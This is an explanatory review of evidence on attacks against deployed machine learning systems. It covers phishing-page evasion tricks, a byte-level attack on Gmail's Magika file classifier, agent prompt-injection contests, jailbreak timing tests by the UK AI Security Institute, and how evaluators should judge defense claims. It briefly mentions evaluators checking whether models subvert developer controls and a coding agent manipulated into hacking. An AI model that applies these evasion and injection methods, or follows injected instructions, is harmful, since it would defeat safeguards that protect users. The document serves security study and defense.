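Spammers, phishers and malware writers attack machine learning systems every day because filters keep them from reaching their victims. They do it for money rather than to publish papers, so their methods show which attacks people find worth using. Only a fifth of the 88 conference papers that Apruzzese and colleagues counted reported experiments on a real system. Their paper describes two systems that were in use in 2022.

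### Facebook's four layers

A typical paper on evading a spam filter assumes a single classifier that reads a message, blocks or allows it, and lets the sender see the result. Facebook used four layers of defense, and a spammer had to get past all of them:

1. **Automation.** Is a script or bot performing the action?
2. **Access.** Is the account fake or stolen, or did the sender get permission to post in some other illegitimate way?
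3. **Activity.** Does the account behave like a spammer's, for instance by acting unusually fast?
4. **Application.** Does the post itself contain something forbidden, such as nudity or hate speech?

The deep learning models that researchers usually attack mostly sit in the last layer of Facebook's detection system. Black-box attacks on such a model need many queries, and the automation layer blocks rapid series of them. Spammers who get caught can't tell which layer caught them. Facebook might remove the post, ban the account, show a CAPTCHA or wait, and it might treat the same post differently the next time. Attackers therefore get little usable feedback for improving an attack step by step.

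The account gives no figures for how much spam got through, and it was co-written by someone who worked for Meta, Facebook's owner. It shows that fooling the content model was not enough for an attack to succeed, but it can't show how secure the whole system was.

### What phishers changed on their pages

The other system was a commercial phishing detector that examines screenshots of web pages. It combines several image classifiers for tasks such as recognizing logos and finding login forms. In July 2022 it analyzed hundreds of thousands of pages. Among the pages imitating the 40 most targeted sites, it marked 9,174 as uncertain, for human analysts to check. Two of the researchers searched these by eye for possible adversarial examples and stopped after 4,600 pages, when they had found 100.

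Many of the 100 pages combined several tricks.

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicate forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Phishers have used some of these tricks for decades to confuse software that reads text in images. None of the tricks requires a gradient, and Apruzzese and colleagues found no clear sign that anyone had used one. They concluded that attackers would choose these methods over ones that need more computation.

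The study covers one company and one month, and a screenshot can't prove how someone made a page. A bigger problem is that the sample includes only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A fully successful gradient attack would make the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, so the page would never reach an analyst. The study is good evidence that crude tricks were common and worked at least sometimes, but weak evidence that sophisticated ones were rare.

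### How to measure an attacker's costs

Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries. This can be misleading, as it was in a 2021 competition that Apruzzese and colleagues also analyzed. Contestants had to alter the code of ten phishing pages, but not their appearance, until seven detectors each rated them less than 10% likely to be phishing. Four teams fooled every detector with every page.

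The two winners used 320 queries, and the teams behind them used 343, 608 and 9,982. But the winners finished on day 42, while the person in third place, who worked alone, finished on day 12. That gap overstates the difference in work, because the winners were partly waiting to see what their rivals did. The fourth team's queries were automated and probably took little human effort. A criminal who pays for labor but gets queries free might well prefer that team's method.

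In 2022, the head of AI at Sophos, a security company, said that the expensive part of using adversarial examples is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious pattern for defenders to recognize, rather than the calculation behind each example. He also asked why a company should prioritize adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already get past its detectors.

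### A small change that misled Gmail

A gradient attack did offer a shortcut past Gmail's malware scanning. Running every scanner on every attachment would be too slow, so Gmail first identifies the file's type, partly with a neural network called Magika, and then sends the file to a specialized scanner. If an attacker gets Magika to mistake a malicious document for another kind of file, the document may go to a scanner that isn't designed to detect the malicious content, and the attacker doesn't have to fool the right one.

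In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked this step with Google's permission. Google had published Magika, and Gmail was using the same weights, so the researchers had white-box access. Magika looks at no more than 1,536 bytes of any file, so a few bytes can matter a great deal. Changing 5 bytes made it misidentify 90% of test files when the files didn't have to keep working. When they did, 13 bytes were enough for 90% of files across seven common types.

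The 90% success rate was against Magika alone, and Gmail had other checks. To test the whole system, the researchers sent a malicious PDF to a second account of their own, and it arrived. They had picked a file that popular antivirus programs already missed, and had changed its name in a way that could stop some recipients' devices from opening it. The test shows that malware could get through Gmail, but not how often, because it used only one file.

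They then looked for a defense that Google could use:

- **A privately retrained model.** With 10 changed bytes, attacks designed on the public model succeeded 35% of the time, down from 90%. An attacker who trained more copies could recover most of the lost success.
- **Adversarial training.** Training against 10-byte changes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it below 90%. Attacks that changed more bytes than the model had trained on still succeeded almost every time.
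- **Scrambling with a secret key.** The system partly encrypts the bytes before the model reads them. An attacker who trained 512 substitute models, each with a different key, had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

Google deployed the scrambling in Gmail, although it did not solve the academic problem of adversarial examples. An attacker who obtained the private model or could make enough queries could still fool Magika, and enough random changes sometimes work too. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues say they wanted to stop Magika from being the weakest part of the system, which is a much easier goal.

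The defense helped by that standard. Attackers could previously download the model and compute a small change that usually worked, but now they may have to train hundreds of models for an attack that usually fails. The number of changed bytes matters less, because a malware writer can often alter a thousand unused bytes as easily as ten. The same team designed and attacked the defense, so outsiders need to check the 20% figure.

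### When a robust model is worth its cost

Google's engineers could not accept a large loss of accuracy on ordinary files, and other companies face the same choice. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, offer a simple model of it. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy $A$, a share $p$ of its inputs are attacks, and it falls for all of them. A robust model loses $z$ in accuracy but handles attacks as well as it handles anything else. If an error on an attack costs $r$ times as much as any other error, their model implies that the robust version is worth having when $z$ is below

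$$\frac{r\,p\,A}{1 - p + r\,p}$$

This leaves out the extra cost of training. With 95% accuracy, the largest acceptable loss is:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of an attack relative to an ordinary error | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1× | 0.95 points |
| 1% | 100× | 48 points |
| 0.01% | 100× | 0.94 points |

Raff and colleagues recommend that most companies redesign the surrounding system instead of using robust models. They accept that robust models may be worthwhile where attacks are frequent or unusually costly, as in fraud. The table shows how much the choice depends on the frequency and cost of attacks. A company can estimate what a successful fraud costs, but it has to look for attacks to know how often people attack its model.

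### What practitioners know and monitor

Most practitioners whom researchers have asked do not look for attacks on their models. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews, averaging 80 minutes, with 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through a freelancing website. Nearly half had not heard of attacks designed for machine learning. Only one had ever put a defense in place, and none monitored their models for such attacks. Several thought of security and machine learning as separate fields.

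This lack of interest may often be reasonable, because many of the 21 worked on things like sales forecasts, which few outsiders have a reason to attack. One defense contractor, however, said of such attacks, "we see it all the time." The sample is too small and unrepresentative to estimate how common either situation is.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) measured how exposed systems are through a larger survey of 271 people who work with AI, about one in seven of them in cybersecurity. Only 4.1% described a system that outsiders could attack with full access to the model, while 34.6% described one that outsiders could attack just by being able to submit inputs. People who knew more about AI security did not restrict outsiders' access any more than others did.

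Grosse and colleagues also argue that researchers assume unrealistic numbers of queries. Most of the black-box attacks in their comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range. But these attacks also work on systems that allow more queries, and 24% of respondents reported a higher limit or no limit, so the attacks are more practical than the comparison suggests.

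The respondents described the access they knew about, and the real exposure may be greater. Network intrusion detectors are at the other extreme from Magika. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) describes white-box attacks on them as highly unrealistic because outsiders can't normally see or query these systems, but uses such attacks anyway as a deliberately harsh test.

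Awareness seems to depend on training in security. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites a study in which almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important, but 24% had heard of none of the common attacks. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that professionals with a background in security were more likely to worry about these attacks, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference.

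Only 12 of the 24 volunteers took part in that survey, and some of the recruiting took place at a cybersecurity conference. The team ran six statistical tests on these few answers, so some results could look significant by chance. Both results for security backgrounds would no longer be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The finding is plausible and fits the interviews, but the survey adds little evidence for it.

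### What incident records contain

Public records contain few attacks on AI systems, although the databases are large. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compares the main collections in a table updated in July 2026.

| Collection | Entries | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI incident monitor | over 16,600 | Research papers and media |
| AI Incident Database | over 1,500 | Research papers and media |
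| AVID | over 1,500 | Research papers and media |
| Grosse and colleagues' collection | 32 | Anonymous reports |
| MITRE case studies | 31 | Research papers and media |

The totals include more than attacks on AI, because the three largest collections and MITRE's also cover ethical failures and harm that people do with AI. For example, a fraudster who clones someone's voice uses an AI system without attacking it.

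MITRE, a nonprofit that maintains widely used catalogs of attack methods, also publishes case studies. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, counts 57, though there are probably more by now, and calls them "real-world". But MITRE (2024) said that some case studies in a new batch came from real attacks and others from realistic exercises by red teams, people hired to attack a system as a test.

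The collection of 32 is small but specifically about security. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier reports with new ones and found that many incidents happened because companies had neglected ordinary security and privacy practices. It also notes that published reports tend to leave out crucial facts about the company and the application, so the attacker's motives often remain unclear.

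Some attacks on deployed models are well documented. Mink and colleagues mention people who poisoned the malware detection service VirusTotal so that it labeled harmless files as malicious, and others who fooled the face recognition of the Chinese payment company Ant Group to impersonate its customers. Such attacks are still far less common than the consulting firm Gartner predicted in 2020, when it said that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022.

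Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, reported that incidents involving AI agents are increasing, but that documented attacks on systems in use remain few compared with those in the research literature. They say that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and tampering with suppliers' software, but the studies they cite for this are from 2023 and 2024, so it is not new evidence about 2026. They also list officially cataloged weaknesses in products such as GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Each weakness made an attack possible, but someone may have fixed it before any criminal used it.

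### Easier routes or unseen attacks

The record may be short because attackers have easier ways to get what they want, or because they are attacking models without anyone noticing or reporting it.

The phishing pages are direct evidence for the first explanation. If a blurred logo is enough to evade detection, a phisher has no reason to compute gradients. The many incidents caused by poor basic security are also consistent with it, since an attacker who can steal a password doesn't need to fool a model. Low exposure may also contribute, as Grosse and colleagues suggest, because few outsiders have the access that the most powerful attacks require.

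Most of the evidence for unseen attacks shows only that an attack would go unnoticed if it happened. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people, none of whom monitored for attacks. Grosse and colleagues asked their respondents to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they were to notice an attack, but had to discard the answers because they spread symmetrically around 50 and contained too little information to analyze.

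Even attacks that people notice seldom reach a database. In August 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Yet they found 100 evasive phishing pages in about half of one company's uncertain cases from a single month. The database lacked nearly all of the crude attacks known to have happened, so the absence of sophisticated ones is very weak evidence that they don't occur.

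Companies have reasons not to disclose attacks, including embarrassment and trade secrets. In 2024 MITRE started a scheme for sharing anonymized incident reports, which may help. The EU's AI Act will help only in part. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that it requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but only those that cause certain kinds of harm. If an attacker takes control of an agent without causing such harm, that rule doesn't require the provider to report it. The Act also requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but a slow attack may take longer to discover. Pustozerova and colleagues point to aviation, where the EU requires people to report safety problems and protects those who do.

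For phishing and spam, easier routes are the better supported explanation, at least up to 2022. For attacks that steal a model or extract training data, neither explanation has much direct evidence. Both could be true at once, and several kinds of evidence would help to separate them:

- **Inputs that the detector accepted.** A company could collect phishing pages that its detector passed as safe and that victims later reported. If an attacker had tuned a page to the model, small random changes should often make the detector catch it again. A page with no logo would probably still pass. Many finely tuned pages would support the idea that attacks go unseen.
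- **Old files.** Google could run past attachments through both the old and new versions of Magika, then examine those that the old version misidentified because of a few odd bytes.
- **Attackers' reactions.** If attackers use crude tricks because they are easier, some should switch to more sophisticated methods once a company blocks those tricks. If sophisticated attacks are already common, better monitoring should reveal them without any such change.

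The first of these tests would need a large sample. If one accepted page in 10,000 came from a gradient attack, a company would have to examine about 30,000 randomly chosen pages to have a 95% chance of including at least one, since $0.9999^{30{,}000} \approx 0.05$. Checking pages that victims reported would be more efficient, but it would miss any attack that nobody noticed.

### Whether AI tools change the attacker's choice

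AI tools can now do much of the skilled work in a cyberattack. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studies a year of such cases at Anthropic and questions the old assumption that technical sophistication shows how dangerous an attacker is. In an operation that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, a state-sponsored group manipulated the company's coding agent into trying to break into targets around the world with little human help. The group used 30 techniques, about as many as attackers the company rates as medium risk. The group had to mislead the model but mainly used it as a tool against other people's systems, so the case should be counted separately from attacks on detectors.

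Cheaper expertise doesn't automatically make attackers switch methods. Suppose a crude phishing trick costs $10 and a gradient attack with the same result costs $1,000. If AI makes both ten times cheaper, at $1 and $100, the attacker still chooses the crude trick.

Attackers' choice could change if AI reduces the work of the harder attack much more than that of the crude one, or if defenders block the crude one. The first is plausible because many criminals lack specialized knowledge. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues point out that writing malware and constructing adversarial examples usually take different skills. An AI agent could construct the adversarial examples for someone who only knows how to write malware, and *Claudini* showed that agents can already devise new attack algorithms. An agent could also do the engineering, which the head of AI at Sophos considered the expensive part.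 The phishing study recorded what attackers found worthwhile when they had to do that work themselves, so it is weaker evidence about attackers who can leave the work to an agent.

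## Contests and commissioned tests on deployed chatbots and agents

Criminals don't publish their failed attacks, but people invited by a company or government to attack an AI system often leave a record of both failures and successes. Some of them get to test models before release. The contest that Nasr and colleagues ran used defenses from research papers, while other contests and tests have targeted the models that companies sell.

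### A contest with 1.8 million attempts

From March 8 to April 6, 2025, almost 2,000 people competed to make AI agents break their rules. The security company Gray Swan AI hosted the contest, and the contest's sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models succeeded.

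Contestants did not know which model they were attacking. In each of the 44 scenarios, the agent had a job, some rules and a set of simulated tools, and the contestant had a goal, such as seeing another patient's medical records. An automated judge decided whether an attempt had worked, and government experts could review appeals. The contest used real models, several of them not yet released, but the shops and hospital records were made up. It therefore tested the models without the permission checks and human approval that a company might add around them in a product.

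Contestants' prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly in the chat. When the goal was a forbidden action, such as an illegal purchase, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%.

The overall success rate was 12.7% by session but only about 3.4% by attempt, presumably because contestants often tried several times in one session.

Attackers repeatedly broke every model on every kind of goal, so whether a model could be broken did not distinguish one from another. This is unsurprising given 1.8 million attempts. Spread evenly, they come to about 1,860 for each model in each scenario, enough to find at least one failure in most models that fail only once in 1,000 attempts. The models did differ in how often attacks succeeded, and Anthropic's Claude models resisted best.

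The organizers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. A single attempt worked in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and for most models ten attempts were enough in nearly all scenarios. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks on other models, only 12% worked. The contest's organizers had tens of thousands of successes to choose from, which may explain much of the difference. Their replays are better evidence of what an attacker with an excellent collection of attacks could do than of what someone starting from nothing could do.

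A smaller contest shows how a defense can be broken and still stop most people. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in September 2025, with purpose-built challenges and 217 active players. About 98% of them solved the introductory task, but only about 34%, or more than 70 people, solved the last one, which had several layers of defense. Some of the others may have run out of time or interest.

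Inviting many attackers helps because they find different weaknesses. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, which used language models as attackers, three attackers together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were about equally resistant overall, but in one scenario attackers won 9 of 15 contests against Claude Opus 4.6 and 1 of 15 against GPT-5.4. A single team that tested only that scenario would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was far more secure.

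### How long experts need to break a model

The UK AI Security Institute's own staff also attack companies' models, with the companies' cooperation. They look for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, they had found one for every system tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

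By that measure, safeguards had made no progress. But the institute also recorded how long its experts needed to break them. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, gave more of these times.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart (biological misuse) | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
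| One system, other harmful requests and biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours | about 30 |
| Recent systems from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours | about 10 |

The experts broke every system, but some were much harder to break than others. If an expert's time costs $100 an hour, the first jailbreak in the table cost about $17 and the second more than $700. A well-funded group would pay either price. A curious teenager might manage the first but would probably give up on the second, since the institute expects novices to need far longer than its experts.

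Delay can also be useful. The AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models give society time to prepare before the same abilities become cheap and widely available elsewhere.

#### What the fortyfold increase means

The 10 minutes and the 7 hours measure slightly different work. For the first system, the experts used a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent finding it. For the second, they had to develop a new attack. If that attack leaked and the company had not yet fixed the weakness, the next attacker might need only a few minutes instead of 7 hours.

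Some of the increase may also come from the choice of systems. The institute does not name the two systems or say whether the same company made both. Recent systems from different companies differed by a factor of ten, so comparing a careless company's model with a careful company's later one would exaggerate how much the field had improved.

Luck could also play a part, because there is only one time for each system. Suppose an expert is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any minute of work. Two equally strong systems would then produce times that differ by a factor of 42 or more (7 hours divided by 10 minutes) with probability

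$$\frac{2}{1+42} \approx 5\%$$

So luck alone is an unlikely explanation, though not an impossible one. Davies himself calls time a "pretty rough metric".

He attributes the improvement to companies' deliberate effort rather than to smarter models. The institute found that models' general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks from the Gray Swan contest. The companies that improved had added special training and filters that monitor conversations, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The institute tested those classifiers and worked with Anthropic to fix the weaknesses it found.

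Companies often build such filters for one kind of request, which would explain why the same model could take 5 hours to break for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harms. A chatbot that withstood hours of expert attack may therefore also have produced the hateful text that someone sees on social media. Safeguards for open-weight models have improved much less, partly because the developer can't repair copies that people already have.

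These times come from systems released in 2024 and 2025. They are good evidence that defensive effort can make a jailbreak take longer, but not of how long one takes on a model released in late 2026.

Companies' own reports on prompt injection need similarly careful reading. Google DeepMind attacked Gemini models both with and without its product defenses, but the models, tasks and number of attempts also differed, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure how much the product defenses help.

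### Who decides what gets tested

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute has no legal power to demand access to a model and relies on companies' goodwill. Kelly (2026), citing *Politico*, reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that in September 2026 the White House asked the two companies to keep their newest models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. Neither company had responded to his questions by publication. The companies had released the models on September 22, so if the report is right, customers got them before the institute could run its usual tests.

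Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outside evaluators work inside the companies. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, now has access similar to an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't publish everything because some information would help malicious actors or competitors. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

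A company that commissions a test can still redact the evidence behind its conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The assessment was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not about attacks, but a security assessment under the same terms could leave readers with little means of checking its conclusions.

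OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators. They can publish after OpenAI removes confidential information, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Critics told NPR that the evaluators' access was too narrow because they couldn't see the company's internal messages and were restricted in which employees they could talk to. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to others and that it expected the relationships to deepen.

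Apollo Research has published some of the most detailed terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- **Redactions.** OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.
- **Conversations with staff.** Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

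Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as essential to the project. That right is valuable because readers can tell that something is missing, whereas they may never learn that an ordinary private test took place.

Most of this new access is for purposes other than measuring how hard a product is to attack. Apollo's six staff will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior. Neither project will show how long an outsider needs to jailbreak ChatGPT or hijack an agent that reads email.

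### Results that come late or not at all

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is common practice in computer security, and publishing a working attack immediately would put users at risk. But it means that readers may not learn about a weakness until it has been fixed.

Some testers withhold details permanently. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), the industry consortium MLCommons tested eight open-weight models with known jailbreaks. It consulted industry partners about what to publish and kept the prompts and code private, though authorized auditors and trusted researchers can examine the evidence. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train their models specifically for the test.

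The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, but most of the increase came from the three smaller models, which rose by about 21 percentage points on average. If the overall figure weights all eight models equally, the five larger ones hardly changed on average. Maple and colleagues warn that this may reflect real resistance, failure to understand the altered prompts, or grading errors. They used only known, single-message attacks, so a determined attacker might do much better.

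Selective publication can distort results even when every published figure is accurate. Suppose a company hires five testers who each need two hours on average to break its product, with the same chance of success in every minute. The longest of their five times will average

$$2\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{5}\right) \approx 4.6 \text{ hours}$$

If the company publishes only that time, its product will look more than twice as hard to break as it is. None of these sources shows a company doing this, but readers can't rule it out unless they know how many tests took place.

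### Prizes, repairs and banned accounts

Contestants and criminals have different incentives. The Gray Swan contest offered $171,800 in prizes, or less than $3 per successful attack and about $86 per contestant. Someone who could empty a company's bank account would have reason to try much harder. The prizes also rewarded speed and the number of successes, so contestants had a reason to leave a model that was hard to break for an easier one, while a thief who wants one company's data may have no other target. However, contestants risked nothing by trying, and the evidence from detection systems shows that many phishers use crude tricks.

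A result can also go out of date quickly. When the institute's experts find a jailbreak, they help the company fix it, so the time they measured may describe a product that no longer exists. The fix may block a whole family of attacks or only the one they reported. The next model or filter can then raise or lower that time.

Contests also tend to leave out the consequences of getting caught. The Gray Swan contestants averaged about 900 attempts each. A company that noticed hundreds of attacks from one customer could close the account. The AI Security Institute lists detecting and banning malicious users among the safeguards companies may use.

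Even an unreliable ban could make a large difference. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. With 900 attempts and no bans, an attacker is almost certain to succeed. If every failed attempt also carries a 5% chance of losing the account, the chance of succeeding before that happens is

$$\frac{0.01}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.95} \approx 17\%$$

The attacker would then need about six accounts on average. That is a nuisance if accounts are free and anonymous, but a serious obstacle if each one requires a verified identity. Prompt injection is harder to punish this way, because the account belongs to the victim and the attacker may not have one.

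## How an evaluator should read and correct the published record

An evaluator who approves a product or chooses its defenses usually works from papers, contest results and the supplier's own tests. Suppose a company wants an assistant that reads customers' emails and can pay refunds. A supplier offers a filter against prompt injection, citing a paper in which it stopped 98% of attacks. That figure may be accurate, but the company can learn little from it about how much money it would lose.

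### Settle the claim before the numbers

The evaluator should start with the company's own threat model, because the paper's may be different. Here the attacker is anyone who can send an email. They want a refund, can write as many messages as they like, and can see from their bank balance which ones worked, but they can't see the filter's scores. The harm is money paid out, so an injection that only makes the assistant reply in rhyme doesn't count. In their 2019 guide to testing, Carlini and colleagues give a similar example from malware detection, where defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, and not about harmless programs flagged as malicious.

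The guide also gives three reasons for studying defenses: to stop real attackers, to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, and to measure how far machines fall short of people. Only research done for the first reason needs a realistic attacker. Research done for the other two may be good science but a poor basis for deciding what to buy.

The next step is to restate the supplier's claim as narrowly as the evidence requires. "Stopped 98% of prompt injections" might become "flagged 490 of 500 English instructions from a list that the designers could read while they trained the filter". The narrower claim is probably true, but it doesn't cover instructions in French, text inside images, or an attacker who has bought the same filter to practice on.

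### Look for results that can't be right

A few published results are impossible, such as Sabre's accuracy on images that an attacker could turn completely grey. Others only suggest that the attack was too weak. Carlini and colleagues list several patterns to expect when the attacks on an image classifier work properly:

- An attack that takes many steps beats one that takes a single step.
- Larger permitted changes to the image give a higher success rate, which eventually reaches 100%.
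- Attacks that use gradients beat attacks that don't, and random noise does worse than a white-box attack.
- Doubling the number of steps makes no difference. If it does, the attack stopped too early.

If a paper's results break one of these patterns, the evaluator should suspect that the test is flawed before crediting the defense. Similar checks work for language models. Attackers who know how a defense works should do at least as well as those who don't, and extra attempts should never lower the share of tasks on which an attack has succeeded.

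Averages can also hide successful attacks. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 40 of 100 images, with 10 images in common. Each attack alone suggests a robust accuracy of 60%. But an attacker who uses whichever attack works on each image fools the classifier on 70, so robust accuracy is at most 30%.

### Ask who attacked it and how hard they tried

The evaluator needs to know whether the attackers were outsiders, what they knew about the defense, how much time and money they had, and whether their attack can break any model at all. To check this last point, Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a new attack on defenses that others have broken and on models that the tester has deliberately built with a flaw.

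*APEX* (2026), a paper on a defense for AI agents, reports that no attack succeeded against the defense on two benchmarks. The designers also tried AutoDojo, Ma and colleagues' automated attacker, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent. It did little better than the original fixed attacks, so they left it out of the adaptive tests they reported. They were right that a weak attack can't show that a defense is strong, and they disclosed the decision. But AutoDojo isn't always weak. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, Ma and colleagues used it on five defenses that had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero, and it raised the rate against all of them except Progent. An evaluator should therefore ask for the omitted figures and for a test with an attack that clearly works on the undefended agent.

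### Compare the defense with no defense

Suppose the 500 planted instructions succeed 15 times without the supplier's filter and 10 times with it. Of the 490 attacks that failed with the filter on, the filter stopped five, and the assistant would have resisted the other 485 without it. The supplier's 98% would be the same however those 490 were divided between the filter and the assistant.

A defense can also reduce successful attacks by making the agent less useful. *APEX* reports that a rival product, StackOne, rejected more of the agent's actions when attacks adapted to it. Attack success fell, but the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks. This result comes from a competitor, though anyone with access to both products could check it.

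False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If a company receives 10,000 emails a day and 10 are attacks, a filter that catches 90% of attacks and flags 2% of harmless emails produces about 209 alerts, of which 9 are real. Checking them at a minute each takes about three and a half hours a day. Carlini and colleagues ask designers of such defenses to publish a curve showing how many ordinary inputs the defense rejects at each setting.

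Attack success should also be reported as a curve, because a single figure applies to only one budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports such a curve for AI agents that solve hacking challenges, counting a challenge as solved at a given budget only if the agent's fees stayed within it. *GPT-Red* plots success against the number of queries to the defended model. The invented numbers below show why this matters.

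| Most the attacker will spend per task | Success against defense A | Success against defense B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 5% | 20% |
| $10 | 30% | 23% |
| $100 | 90% | 25% |

A looks better in a test that stops at $1, but B looks far better in one that continues to $100. A company that pays $5 refunds might reasonably choose A, but one whose assistant can transfer $50,000 should choose B.

Finally, the evaluator should ask the supplier for every serious attempt to break the defense, including the failed ones that papers rarely report.

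### How much a failed attack should raise confidence

The value of a failed attack depends on how often the same attack would have broken a bad defense. Suppose there is one sound defense for every 16 unsound ones, as in the earlier example of conference reviewing. Suppose also that a sound defense always survives a test. Then

$$\text{chance that a survivor is sound} = \frac{1}{1 + 16 \times (\text{share of unsound defenses that survive})}$$

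A test that breaks 80% of unsound defenses leaves 3.2 of the 16 unbroken on average. Adding the one sound defense makes 4.2 survivors, so a defense that survives the test has about a 24% chance of being sound.

| Tests survived | Unsound defenses left for each sound one | Chance that a survivor is sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 6% |
| One that breaks 10% of unsound defenses | 14.4 | 6.5% |
| One that breaks 80% | 3.2 | 24% |
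| Two independent tests that each break 80% | 0.64 | 61% |
| Three independent tests that each break 80% | 0.128 | 89% |

About 15 independent weak tests would provide as much evidence as one strong test. The chance that a defense is sound also depends on the share of defenses that were sound to begin with. If half were, surviving one strong test would raise that chance to 83%.

Nobody knows the true break rate of any test. A tester can estimate it by running the attack on defenses known to be unsound, but the estimate will probably be too high, because defenses that others have already broken tend to be easier to break.

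#### Why similar teams add less

The last two rows of the table hold only if each new test breaks 80% of the unsound defenses that earlier tests missed. Teams that read the same papers and use the same code are unlikely to do that. If the second and third teams each break only half of the remaining unsound defenses, the chance that a survivor is sound rises to 38% and then 56%, instead of 61% and 89%. If all three teams run the same attack, the chance stays at 24%.

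Tests by different AI systems may not be independent either. In *Claudini*, the two agents that devised the best attack algorithms ran on models from different companies, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, yet separately reached the same idea. Jain and colleagues still found more distinct successes by combining three attacker models, but the three together had three times as many contests as any one alone, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. An evaluator who can pay for three tests should choose different methods, such as a gradient attack, a search by a language model, and attacks by a group of people.

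### Why the failure rates of layers don't multiply

Suppliers often combine several defenses. If each of three layers misses 30% of attacks, and the misses are independent, the share that gets through is

$$0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 2.7\%$$

If the same attacks beat all three layers, the share is 30%. The three separate miss rates can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

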